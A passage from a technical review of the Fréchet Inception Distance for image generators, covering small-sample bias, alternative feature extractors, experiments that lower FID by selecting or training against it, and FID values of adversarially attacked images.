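Some distances between image sets have no such bias. The best known is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues proposed in 2018. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are, and compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

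MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Here $x$ and $x'$ are images from one set, and $y$ and $y'$ are images from the other. The estimate averages over all pairs except those of an image with itself.

For example, with a single feature and the kernel $k(x,y) = xy$, the formula reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$. The product of the feature values of two different images from the first set averages $\mu_1^2$, as the formula requires. An image paired with itself contributes $x^2$, which averages $\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2$, so including self-pairs makes the estimate too large on average. Without them, the estimate is right on average for any number of images.

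FID has no equivalent fix, because the square root in its formula cannot be written as an average over pairs. Chong and Forsyth report that Bińkowski and colleagues showed that no estimator of FID is unbiased for all distributions. RTD comes close to such a fix by using separate batches, which similarly keeps an image from being multiplied by itself.

Ibrahim and colleagues computed KID on the same reduced sets of X-rays. KID changed by half a percent or less on average while FID rose, which is good evidence that the rise in FID came from the estimator and not from the images. The same generator had the best KID and the best FID in 38 of 42 groups.

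Kernel Inception Distance (KID) estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can be imprecise. Chong and Forsyth suggest that KID's relatively high variance is why few researchers adopted it. An estimate can be negative for a good generator. KID is also on a different scale from FID, so it cannot be compared with published FID values.

### Correlating FID with other measurements

A study that plots FID against another measure, such as robust accuracy or human ratings, needs the same number of images for every generator. A bias that all generators share moves every point equally and leaves the correlation unchanged, but unequal numbers of images move the points by different amounts and can change it. The ImageNet errors above imply that going from 50,000 images to 10,000 adds about three points to the FID, far more than the differences between leading generators. Differences in $K$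 remain even when the numbers are equal, and Chong and Forsyth object for this reason to an earlier study that correlated FID with human ratings.

The reference set must also be the same. Ibrahim and colleagues found that generated X-rays had a median FID 13.1% lower for patient groups that the generators had never seen in training than for well-represented ones. The difference persisted at equal sample sizes and with KID. The real images of a rare group may be more alike, which makes them easier to match, and the researchers do not conclude that the generators were better at unfamiliar groups.

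Repeated draws of images show how much of a difference in FID is due to chance. In *ArtFID*, Wright and Ommer (2022) computed an FID-based score for 13 methods of redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting, using five draws of 50,000 images for each method. The resulting ranking agreed slightly better with people's preferences when they extrapolated FID to unlimited images. But new draws from one trained generator do not show how much FID varies between training runs. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained the same X-ray generator three times, its Inception FID averaged 74.7 with a standard deviation of 5.7.

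When two similar generators are each tested on 50,000 images against the same reference, an FID gap of 0.3 is several times the scatter between draws and probably real. But the same gap between values from two different papers could come entirely from a difference in the number of images, because by the $K/N$ rule, using 35,000 images instead of 50,000 is enough to produce it.

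## How does the feature extractor change FID?

FID compares image sets using features that Inception-v3 learned by classifying photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If two sets differ in a way that is irrelevant to those classes, their features may barely differ, and FID will stay low. Other extractors are sensitive to other differences, and some of them rank the same generators differently.

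Strictly, FID is the Fréchet distance computed on Inception features. The same formula applied to another network's features gives distances on a different scale, because multiplying all features by a constant $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. A distance of 200 with one network can therefore indicate a closer match than a distance of 5 with another.

### What Inception-v3 responds to

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, looked for the parts of an image that influence FID most. They took the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and computed how sensitive FID was to each position in the network's last 8-by-8 grids. This gave a heat map for the added image. They checked the maps by adding noise to images, and found that noise in the regions marked as important raised FID more than noise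 over an equal area elsewhere.

On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the important regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-v3 assigns these photographs to classes such as "bow tie", "seat belt" and "mortarboard", and the heat maps highlighted where such objects would be. ImageNet has several cat classes, and the heat maps for cat photographs were much better centred on the animal.

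This happens because the features come from the last stage before classification. Inception-v3 computes each class score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 features plus a constant, so its training favoured features that are useful in those sums. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed FID from the class scores instead and found that it was almost perfectly correlated with standard FID across snapshots of one generator during training.

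### Lowering FID by selecting images

If FID depends this much on ImageNet classes, a set of generated faces might get a lower FID just by containing the right number of images that Inception-v3 classifies as "seat belt". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with the GAN StyleGAN2, without changing the generator or its images. They counted the classes that Inception-v3 predicted for 50,000 real images. Then they generated images and discarded any whose predicted class had already reached its count in the real images, until all the counts matched. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five data sets.

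In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 candidates, gave each candidate $x_i$ a weight $w_i$, and searched for the weights that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \mathrm{FID}\left(\mu_r,\Sigma_r,\mu_g(w),\Sigma_g(w)\right), \qquad \mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features, and $\Sigma_g(w)$ is the covariance of the generated images' features, computed with the same weights. The researchers then drew 50,000 images from the candidates, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The table shows the Fréchet distances for faces before and after each kind of selection.

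| Extractor used for scoring | Random images | Classes matched | All features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 | 3.85 |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.64 |

The selected images did not look clearly better, even though FID fell by two-thirds, which would normally count as a breakthrough. The 10% of candidates with the largest weights and the 10% with the smallest both contained realistic and visibly faulty images in about equal proportions. The Fréchet distance fell by 37% when computed with features from ResNet-50, which is also an ImageNet classifier. It fell by only 13% with SwAV, which learned without class labels, and by 4% with CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

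Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a case where the CLIP distance detected a difference in image quality that FID missed. Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose training relies on a network pretrained on ImageNet, had about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, but its faces were more distorted. The CLIP distance was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2. This is evidence that the CLIP distance didn't stay nearly flat simply because CLIP is insensitive to image quality. The case also shows that FID can be misleadingly low by accident, here probably because the pretrained network led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-like details of the photographs especially well.

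Replacing the Fréchet formula with a kernel distance does not fix the problem if the extractor stays the same. KID also uses Inception features, and it fell by 87.5% when faces were selected to lower only FID.

### When two extractors disagree

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared extractors with human judgement. They mixed images from 41 generators, trained on four data sets, with real training images. More than 1,000 paid participants viewed the images one at a time and judged whether each was real or fake, giving 207,000 responses. A generator's human error rate is the share of these judgements that were wrong, so a higher rate means more convincing images.

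People generally found images from diffusion models the most realistic, but GANs often had a lower FID. The table shows all eight generators of bedroom photographs, ordered by FID. DINOv2 is a large network trained on unlabelled images.

| Generator | Kind | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 547.61 | 0.15 |
| ADM with dropout | diffusion | 2.20 | 59.64 | 0.39 |
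| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 636.35 | 0.14 |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 239.79 | 0.22 |
| Unleashing Transformers | transformer | 3.58 | 440.04 | 0.21 |
| iDDPM | diffusion | 4.54 | 166.19 | 0.30 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 5.18 | 229.76 | 0.27 |
| Consistency model | one-step | 8.27 | 428.99 | 0.16 |

Projected GAN has a clearly better FID than iDDPM (2.23 against 4.54), but its DINOv2 distance is almost four times higher (636 against 166), and its images fooled people far less often. The DINOv2 distance ranks the eight generators in the same order as the human error rate, except that two neighbours are swapped.

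Greater variety also improves FID, but people judging one image at a time cannot see it, so the GANs might have a low FID because their images are more varied. Stein and colleagues measured variety within each class on ImageNet, and their results show that variety does not explain the disagreement. GigaGAN, for example, matched the variety of the training images less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet had a better FID than many of them.

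The choice of extractor mattered more than the distance formula. For any given extractor, the usual Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to unlimited images and the kernel distance ranked the generators in essentially the same way. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet, concentrated on the same narrow parts of the image as Inception-v3. Large versions of DINOv2, CLIP and MAE (a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images) matched human judgement much better. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2. They found a smaller version of CLIP, the one Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used, less suitable.

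The exception was CIFAR-10, the data set that matters most for robustness research, where FID correlated strongly with human judgement. But the 13 generators had FIDs from 1.79 to 48.29, and a correlation over such a wide range is little evidence that FID ranks the best few correctly. StyleGAN-XL had a lower FID than LSGM, a diffusion model (1.87 against 2.12), but a higher DINOv2 distance (204.60 against 148.27). LSGM also did better on human error rate, where higher is better, by 0.44 to 0.40.

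### CLIP with a kernel distance

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, changed both the extractor and the formula. They argue that Inception features poorly represent the varied output of text-to-image generators and do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Their measure, CMMD, compares CLIP features using maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images (*Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, 2025), which cover a much wider range of subjects than ImageNet's classes.

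The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where $s$ sets the distance at which two feature vectors stop counting as similar. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so unlike FID it can tell apart distributions with the same mean and covariance. Jayasumana and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024). They compare one round Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$ with an equal mixture of four, centred at distance $\lambda$ from the origin along the axes. If each of the four has variance $\sigma^2-\lambda^2/2$, the Fréchet distance stays at zero while the clusters move apart.

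*M3-Score* (2026) summarises their findings on real generators, reporting that FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even improve when images are distorted, while CMMD behaves consistently. CMMD changes both the features, from Inception to CLIP, and the distance, from Fréchet to a Gaussian-kernel distance, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. Stein and colleagues' rankings suggest that CLIP matters more than the kernel. In Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' selection experiment, a Gaussian-kernel distance on Inception features fell by 88% on faces, so switching to that kernel without changing the features would not have exposed the problem.

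### Training a generator against an extractor

Researchers have also trained generators directly on Fréchet distances, which puts much more pressure on the extractor's blind spots than selecting images does. Early attempts estimated the distance from one batch of images at a time, which was too noisy to work on a large scale. Yang and colleagues, whose running averages solved this problem, took one small generator, trained copies of it against different extractors, and scored each copy with all of them. To put the scores on one scale, they divided each distance by that of the real validation images:

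$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

Validation images score 1 by definition. The last column averages this ratio over six extractors: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP (which, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images). None of the copies in the table were trained against CLIP, so CLIP is an independent check.

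| Trained against | FID | DINOv2 ratio | SigLIP ratio | CLIP ratio | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 3.31 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training against Inception-v3 cut FID by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by a tenth. The resulting images were about half as far from the training set as real validation images by FID, but 21 times as far by CLIP. Training against SigLIP more than doubled FID, but it halved the CLIP ratio and produced images with better object structure.

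For this generator, lowering FID did not worsen the other measures. The result was different for JiT-B, a diffusion model that normally needs many steps per image. After Yang and colleagues trained it against Inception-v3 to produce images in one step, FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76, but the average over six extractors rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The switch from many steps to one may explain part of the rise.

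Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer cleaner evidence in *AdvFD* because they followed JiT-B through a single training run. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. They call this Fréchet hacking. They also froze a generator and searched for one fixed noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern was clearly visible and made the images worse, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56.

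To address this, Gao and colleagues add an extractor that changes during training. It learns to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, while the generator learns to reduce it. The extractor could increase the distance just by multiplying its features by a large constant, so they rescale the features to give those of the real images a fixed mean and covariance. On two larger versions of JiT, adding this extractor lowered the average distance over several extractors by 32% to 41% compared with using fixed extractors alone.

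### Images far from ImageNet

Medical images share little with ImageNet photographs, so a network trained on medical images might be a better feature extractor for them than Inception-v3. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on retinal images in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*. They computed seven distances with four extractors, including RETFound, which was pretrained on retinal images, and checked whether a lower distance meant that the generated images were more useful for training.

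One task was to recognise glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. The training set had 78,537 images without referable glaucoma and only 2,616 with it, so Wu and colleagues generated 75,921 more glaucoma images to balance the classes. They used ten versions of StyleGAN3, a GAN, saved at successive points in its training. FID fell steadily from 175.99 for the first version to 17.30 for the last, and the RETFound distance fell from 41.77 to 9.26. But the classifiers tended to do worse with images from the later versions. The rank correlation between FID and the classifiers' score was 0.69, which means that in about 38 of the 45 pairs of versions, the one with the higher FID gave the better classifiers. The correlation for the RETFound distance was similar, at 0.64.

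With diffusion models, each tested at only seven settings, the correlations were in the expected direction but too weak to distinguish from chance, both for glaucoma and for outlining layers of the retina in cross-sectional scans. The StyleGAN3 result is statistically significant, but its ten generator versions came from one training run and are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Wu and colleagues do not identify the cause of the reversal, and they tested the classifiers only on unaltered images.

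Changing the extractor made little difference here. Nearly all pairs of distances, including those based on RETFound, ranked the generators similarly. This does not contradict the bedroom results, because most of the comparisons here were between earlier and later versions of one generator, or between shorter and longer sampling with one diffusion model. The differences in quality were large enough to show up with any of the extractors. The bedroom generators, by contrast, were all fairly good and came from different families.

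### Software and resizing

Papers that all use Inception-v3 can still report different FID values for the same generator. The deep-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch each supply their own trained copy of the network. For the same StyleGAN2 faces, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow copy and 3.69 with the PyTorch copy. Repeated measurements varied by only about 0.05.

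The way images are resized also affects FID. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022), cited by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, found that the resizing functions in common libraries do not smooth images properly before shrinking them. This creates false patterns, called aliasing, which noticeably change the score. Clean-FID, a corrected version of the measure, avoids them. On Wu and colleagues' retinal scans, Clean-FID was 14 to 20 points higher than ordinary FID but ranked the generators in the same order.

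FID also depends on how the real images are prepared. Stein and colleagues shrank the FFHQ photographs from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side with a Lanczos filter and measured an FID of 5.30 for a generator whose published FID was 4.30. When they used a box filter, as the original researchers had, they got 4.30. The two filters produce nearly identical photographs, but the resulting difference in FID is larger than the difference between many leading generators.

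### Why researchers still use FID

FID needs no human raters and is quick to calculate once the images exist. Almost every paper on image generation reports it, so researchers can compare new results with years of earlier work if they use the same software, number of images and real images. A paper that reported only a DINOv2 distance would have far fewer results to compare with.

FID also tracks large differences in quality well. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticise FID, but they consider high values a fairly reliable sign of failed training and the metric a dependable way to follow a training run. They also say that a lower FID usually means better images when researchers adjust the settings of one generator. They base this partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. They warn about comparisons between generators with different architectures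 or training methods, and recommend confirming any improvement with an extractor that was not trained on ImageNet. Averaging over six extractors, as Yang and colleagues do, is one way to do this, though they do not consider it a substitute for human judgement.

### Extractors and attacked classifiers

The Fréchet distance between Projected GAN's bedroom images and real ones is small with Inception-v3 features but large with DINOv2 features. Both measurements are correct, so a claim that two image sets have a small Fréchet distance is incomplete without the name of the extractor.

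None of the common extractors is an obvious choice for measuring robustness. Inception-v3 was trained to classify ImageNet photographs and CLIP to match images with captions, while Stein and colleagues favoured DINOv2 because its distances agree with human judgements of realism. They caution that the generator with the best DINOv2 distance may not be the best source of training images for a classifier. Agreement with human judgement is an even less suitable criterion for attacked images, which are meant to look unchanged to people. Apart from experiments such as Alfarra and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception, researchers have not chosen extractors for their response to adversarial changes. Even if they did, the extractor's features and weak points may differ from those of the classifier under attack.

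## How large is the FID between clean images and attacked ones?

The FID between clean images and their attacked copies can be below 1 or above 7,000, depending largely on which network the attack targets. An attack on Inception-v3 can push FID into the thousands by changing each pixel value by less than three brightness steps. Attacks on another classifier can make that classifier get almost every image wrong while FID stays below 3.

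### Attacking Inception-v3 itself

Alfarra and colleagues looked for faint changes to real CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images that would make FID as large as possible. FID belongs to a whole set of images, which makes it awkward to attack directly, so they attacked each image separately. For an image $x$ with Inception features $\phi(x)$, they used 100 steps of PGD to find

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2$$

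This objective contains no label. The attacker only tries to move the image's features as far as possible from where they started.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, altering noise images to match the features of real ones, as described for ImageNet. They used 100 steps of gradient descent per image and did not limit the pixel changes. The table shows the FID between the real images and each altered or artificial set.

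| Images compared with the real ones | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| the same images, unaltered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| attacked, ε = 0.005 | 142.45 | 3,013.33 |
| attacked, ε = 0.01 | 473.19 | 7,929.01 |
| noise with matched features | 9.94 | 1.05 |

An ε of 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness steps, a third of the usual limit of 8/255. People cannot distinguish these images from the originals, but their FID is far higher than the 175.99 that an early version of StyleGAN3 scored on retinal photographs. On CIFAR-10, the noise images have an FID almost as low as BigGAN's (8.26).

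The Inception Score failed in the same way. On ImageNet, an attack with ε = 0.01 lowered the score from 250.74 to 2.88, and noise images designed to raise it reached 136.82.

### Why both experiments work

FID cannot exceed the average squared distance between paired features, whichever pairing one chooses. Pairing each altered image $x_i'$ with its original $x_i$ gives, apart from a factor very close to 1,

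$$\mathrm{FID} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i')-\phi(x_i)\|^2$$

In the noise experiment, every term on the right side of the inequality is small, so FID must also be small. The inequality does not involve pixel values, so it holds however different the two images look.

The inequality implies that the attack moved the ImageNet images' features by a root-mean-square distance of at least 89 units (the square root of 7,929). Large movements do not guarantee a large FID, because the features of different images could swap places. But this attack moved the features to places where few or no real images have theirs, which changed the mean, the covariance or both.

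Such small pixel changes can have this effect because PGD sets the direction of each one so that thousands of tiny effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise would mostly cancel. ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels give the attacker 150,528 values to change, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10. This probably explains much of the difference between 7,929 and 473, and why the noise images matched ImageNet's features more closely.

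### Generated faces with visible faults

Alfarra and colleagues also attacked the input of a generator. StyleGAN2 turns a random vector $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$, and $w$ into an image. Users can move $w$ towards its average $\bar{w}$ by replacing it with $\alpha w + (1-\alpha)\bar{w}$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the faces have fewer faults but are more alike.

Without any attack, 70,000 generated faces had an FID of 21.81 at $\alpha = 0.7$, 2.65 at $\alpha = 1$ and 9.31 at $\alpha = 1.3$. The faces at 0.7 looked best but had the worst FID. Alfarra and colleagues count this against FID, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because FID also measures variety, and setting $\alpha$ to 0.7 deliberately removes some.

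They then changed each $z$ to move the features of the generated face away from those of a real photograph. At $\alpha = 1$, FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68 and the faces had obvious artifacts. At $\alpha = 0.7$, it rose to 34.10, although the faces still looked good. FID was therefore slightly better for the set with artifacts. A brief attack on $w$ at $\alpha = 1$ also produced visible artifacts but raised FID only to 6.42, well below the 21.81 for the clean-looking faces.

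The attacker in these tests could change the whole face, so the changes weren't confined to a norm ball. Visibly faulty images can get better FID scores than less faulty ones, as the results show, but the tests don't involve a classifier.

### Replacing Inception-v3 with a robust network

Since the attack exploits Inception-v3, Alfarra and colleagues proposed R-FID, which computes the Fréchet distance with an adversarially trained version of that network. They trained it from scratch on ImageNet, attacking each batch within an ℓ2 ball. They made two versions with different ball sizes, and the one with the larger ball resisted attacks better.

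With that version, the attack at ε = 0.01 gave an R-FID of 4.5 on ImageNet, compared with an ordinary FID of 7,929. The two networks may produce features on different scales, so the ratio may exaggerate the gain. A fairer test compares attacked images with visibly damaged ones on the same scale, as the table does for ImageNet using the more resistant version.

| Change to the images | R-FID |
|---|---|
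| attack, ε = 0.01 | 4.5 |
| blur, standard deviation 1 | 15.54 |
| random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 16.65 |
| blur, standard deviation 4 | 89.11 |
| attack, ε = 0.02 | 92.1 |
| random noise, standard deviation 0.4 | 198.3 |
| attack, ε = 0.03 | 264.6 |
| attack, ε = 0.08 | 960.7 |

At ε = 0.01, attacked images have a lower R-FID from the originals than mildly blurred images do, as they should. At ε = 0.03, just under the usual limit of 8/255, their R-FID is higher than that of images with very strong noise (a standard deviation of about 100 brightness steps, if pixel values run from 0 to 1). Adversarial training raised the ε an attacker needs but did not remove the weakness.

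R-FID is much harder to lower with noise images. When Alfarra and colleagues optimised noise to match the robust network's features, they could only get the R-FID down to 340.

The results for faces are mixed. Without an attack, faces at $\alpha = 0.7$ were still further from real photographs by R-FID than those at $\alpha = 1$ (119.9 against 113.8). After an attack on $z$, the order reversed, with 126.6 at 0.7 and 162.8 at 1. The attacks raised R-FID by 6% at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 43% at $\alpha = 1$, where ordinary FID had risen about twelvefold. They had to damage the faces severely to raise R-FID even this much.

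R-FID keeps the other limits of FID, since it still compares only means and covariances and does not involve the classifier under attack.

### Attacking a different classifier

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier has no reason to change the Inception-v3 features used to compute FID. Some researchers design attacks to keep images looking as natural as possible and report a low FID as evidence of success. Published attacks are therefore partly selected for low FID, but they still show that an attack can fool a classifier while keeping FID low.

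Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, compared ten attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers. Their attack, AdvAD, changes an image gradually over 1,000 very small steps, using the classifier's gradient and no other network. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, tested nine attacks on three data sets. Their attack, SSAH, confines most of the change to edges and fine textures, where people are less likely to see it.

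Both papers report the attack's success rate, which is the share of images it makes the classifier get wrong. The accuracy in the table is 100% minus that rate. FID compares the attacked images with the clean ones.

| Attack | Classifier and data | FID | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 34.93 | 0% | Luo and colleagues |
| SSAH | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.03 | 0.06% | Luo and colleagues |
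| PGD, 8/255 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 35.25 | 1.4% | Li and colleagues |
| SSAH | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.48 | 0.3% | Li and colleagues |
| AdvAD, 8/255 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.42 | 0.3% | Li and colleagues |
| AdvAD, 8/255 | Swin, ImageNet | 1.70 | 0% | Li and colleagues |
| AdvAD, 2/255 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.33 | 3.9% | Li and colleagues |
| AdvAD-X, unrounded | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.23 | 0% | Li and colleagues |

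AdvAD-X, in the last row, changes pixel values by half a brightness step or less on average. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so Li and colleagues fed the unrounded values straight into the classifier. An attacker who can only supply image files could not do this. The other AdvAD rows use rounded images. With a limit of one brightness step, AdvAD still reduced accuracy to 12.6%, with an FID of 0.77.

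Classifiers with standard training normally have near-zero accuracy under attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces accuracy to below 10% for nearly all classifiers without adversarial training.

The size of the norm ball does not determine FID either. The PGD attack on ResNet-50 had three times the radius of Alfarra and colleagues' strongest attack on Inception-v3, but its FID was about 225 times lower. FID also depends on the attack method, even when the classifier and norm ball are the same. Luo and colleagues ran several attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8/255. All of them succeeded on every image, but FID was 14.85 for BIM (an earlier relative of PGD), 27.86 for PGD and 34.93 for AutoAttack.

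An attack with a higher FID can cause fewer errors. Against the ConvNeXt classifier, NCF, an attack that recolours the image, had an FID of 50.52 and reduced accuracy to 40.6%, while AdvAD had an FID of only 5.07 and reduced accuracy to zero.

### The same images shown to other classifiers

Li and colleagues also tested three other networks on images attacked to fool ResNet-50. They varied the number of steps in AdvAD, since fewer, larger steps produce a coarser change. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

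| AdvAD steps | FID | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | MobileNetV2 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | 99.7% | 22.6% | 18.3% | 15.1% |
| 100 | 7.15 | 100% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 19.9% |
| 10 | 30.84 | 100% | 37.6% | 44.3% | 42.9% |

Each row describes one set of images with one FID, but the error rates within a row differ widely. In the first row, ResNet-50 misclassifies nearly every image, while VGG-19 classifies about 85% correctly. The FID of these images alone therefore can't predict the accuracy of both networks.

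In the table, FID rises with the errors of the three networks that were not the target, including Inception-v3, the network FID relies on. FID may therefore be a rough guide to how much an attack disturbs networks in general, although three settings of one attack are little evidence. For ResNet-50, the network under attack, FID varies more than tenfold while the error rate hardly changes.

### Why values from different papers disagree

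Computing FID from only 1,000 images would normally give a very high value because small samples bias it upward. The values above can be close to zero because the clean and attacked sets contain the same photographs, so their sampling errors nearly cancel. The inequality for paired features also holds for any number of images. Comparing the attacked images with a different collection of photographs removes this cancellation and can raise FID by tens of points.

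PGD attacks also differ greatly in strength between papers. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) reports an FID of 72.74 for PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, about twice the 35.25 of Li and colleagues. Both papers also give the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the average squared change to the pixels on a logarithmic scale. These ratios imply a typical change of about 16 brightness steps per value in *ScoreAdv* and about 5 in Li and colleagues' test. The attack in *ScoreAdv* therefore exceeds the usual limit of 8 steps (8/255).

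Huang and Tang's attack uses a diffusion model to generate a new image resembling a reference photograph, and steers each step towards the wrong label. It had the lowest FID of the eight attacks they compared, 44.93, and succeeded on 97.6% of images against ResNet-50. The PGD images in the earlier table had a lower FID, but the two papers' set-ups differ too much to conclude that the diffusion attack's images are less natural.

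### Natural-looking attacks

Attacks that generate new images need not stay within a norm ball. Some do not start from a photograph, so there is no clean original to compare them with. Researchers instead compare the generated images with a large set of unrelated real images.

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) does this with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. A prompt names the true class, and the gradient of a classifier steers the image towards a wrong one. The method adds a second prompt that names both classes, which encourages the model to include some features of the wrong class. This is meant to imitate the mistakes that classifiers make on unaltered photographs.

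The table shows their results for attacks on ResNet-50, with FID measured against ImageNet's validation images. DiffAttack, ACA and NCF alter existing photographs. The last three rows give results for entirely new images.

| Images | Errors by ResNet-50 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| clean photographs | 5.3% | 58.0 |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 64.1 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 65.0 |
| NCF | 74.8% | 69.7 |
| classifier gradient only, random wrong class | 99.6% | 48.9 |
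| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 51.4 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 66.5 |

Two of the generated sets fooled ResNet-50 almost every time and still had a lower FID than clean photographs. This doesn't prove that they are closer to real images, because FID is biased upward more for smaller sets, and the clean set has about 1,000 images while Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 per attack. The $K/N$ rule is unreliable for so few images, but it suggests that the difference in set size alone could raise the clean set's FID by about 16 points relative to the generated sets, more than the gap in the table. With equal numbers of images, the photographs would probably have had a lower FID than these two sets.

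DiffAttack allows a fairer comparison because it starts from the clean photographs, so the clean and attacked sets should contain the same number of images. It raised FID by only 6.1 points, while the error rate rose from 5.3% to 92.5%.

FID was also similar for an attack that transfers well and one that does not. When both attacks aimed for a similar wrong class, FID was 50.2 for the one using the classifier gradient alone and 51.4 for NatADiff. But the error rate averaged over nine classifiers was 45.7% for the gradient-only attack and 68.2% for NatADiff.

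Collins and colleagues also measured FID against ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. More effective attacks did not always have a lower FID to this collection. When NatADiff targeted random wrong classes, its FID to ImageNet-A was 77.3. When it targeted similar classes, it fooled more classifiers, but its FID was 95.9, slightly higher than the 94.7 of clean photographs.

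### A generator that imitates attacked images

A generator can also learn to produce attacked images without using a classifier's gradient. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) demonstrated this in *Deceptive Diffusion* on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They ran PGD on the 60,000 training digits against a small classifier that labelled 99.02% of the test digits correctly. They limited each change to an ℓ2 norm of 2, equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white. The attack succeeded on 51,918 digits.

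They then trained a diffusion model on these attacked digits with their original labels, and it learned to produce misleading images from this data alone. When they generated 100 new images of each digit, the classifier gave 93.6% of them a different label from the one requested. It misclassified only 0.5% of the images from a model trained on the clean digits.

In a further test, Beerens and colleagues replaced a share of the clean training digits with attacked versions, varying that share from 0% to 100%. The classifier's accuracy on the generated digits fell roughly in proportion to that share. The Fréchet distance between generated and real digits rose at every step, and with only attacked training digits it was close to the distance for the PGD images themselves.

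Distance and accuracy moved together here, but Beerens and colleagues measured distance with a modified FID. Because the digits are so small, they replaced Inception-v3 with the classifier under attack and used the 128 features that feed its last layer. They computed the distance separately for each digit and averaged the results. The classifier calculates its class scores from those 128 features alone, so the predicted label cannot change unless they do. Its decisions do not depend on Inception features in this way.

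## Does closeness between image distributions guarantee robustness in theory?

Closeness between image distributions does not by itself make a classifier robust. But if a classifier is robust on synthetic images, and the real images of each class lie close to the synthetic ones, then it is also fairly robust on the real images. A small FID does not establish this kind of closeness.

### Two counterexamples

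Suppose that each image is a single number, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Classifier A predicts the class from the sign of the number. Its boundary is at 0, so an attacker has to move an image by 1 to cause an error. Classifier B gives the same answers as A except in two strips, from 0.98 to 0.99 and from −0.99 to −0.98, where it gives the wrong class. No image lies in either strip, so B also classifies every image correctly, but an attacker has to move an image by only 0.01 to cause an error.

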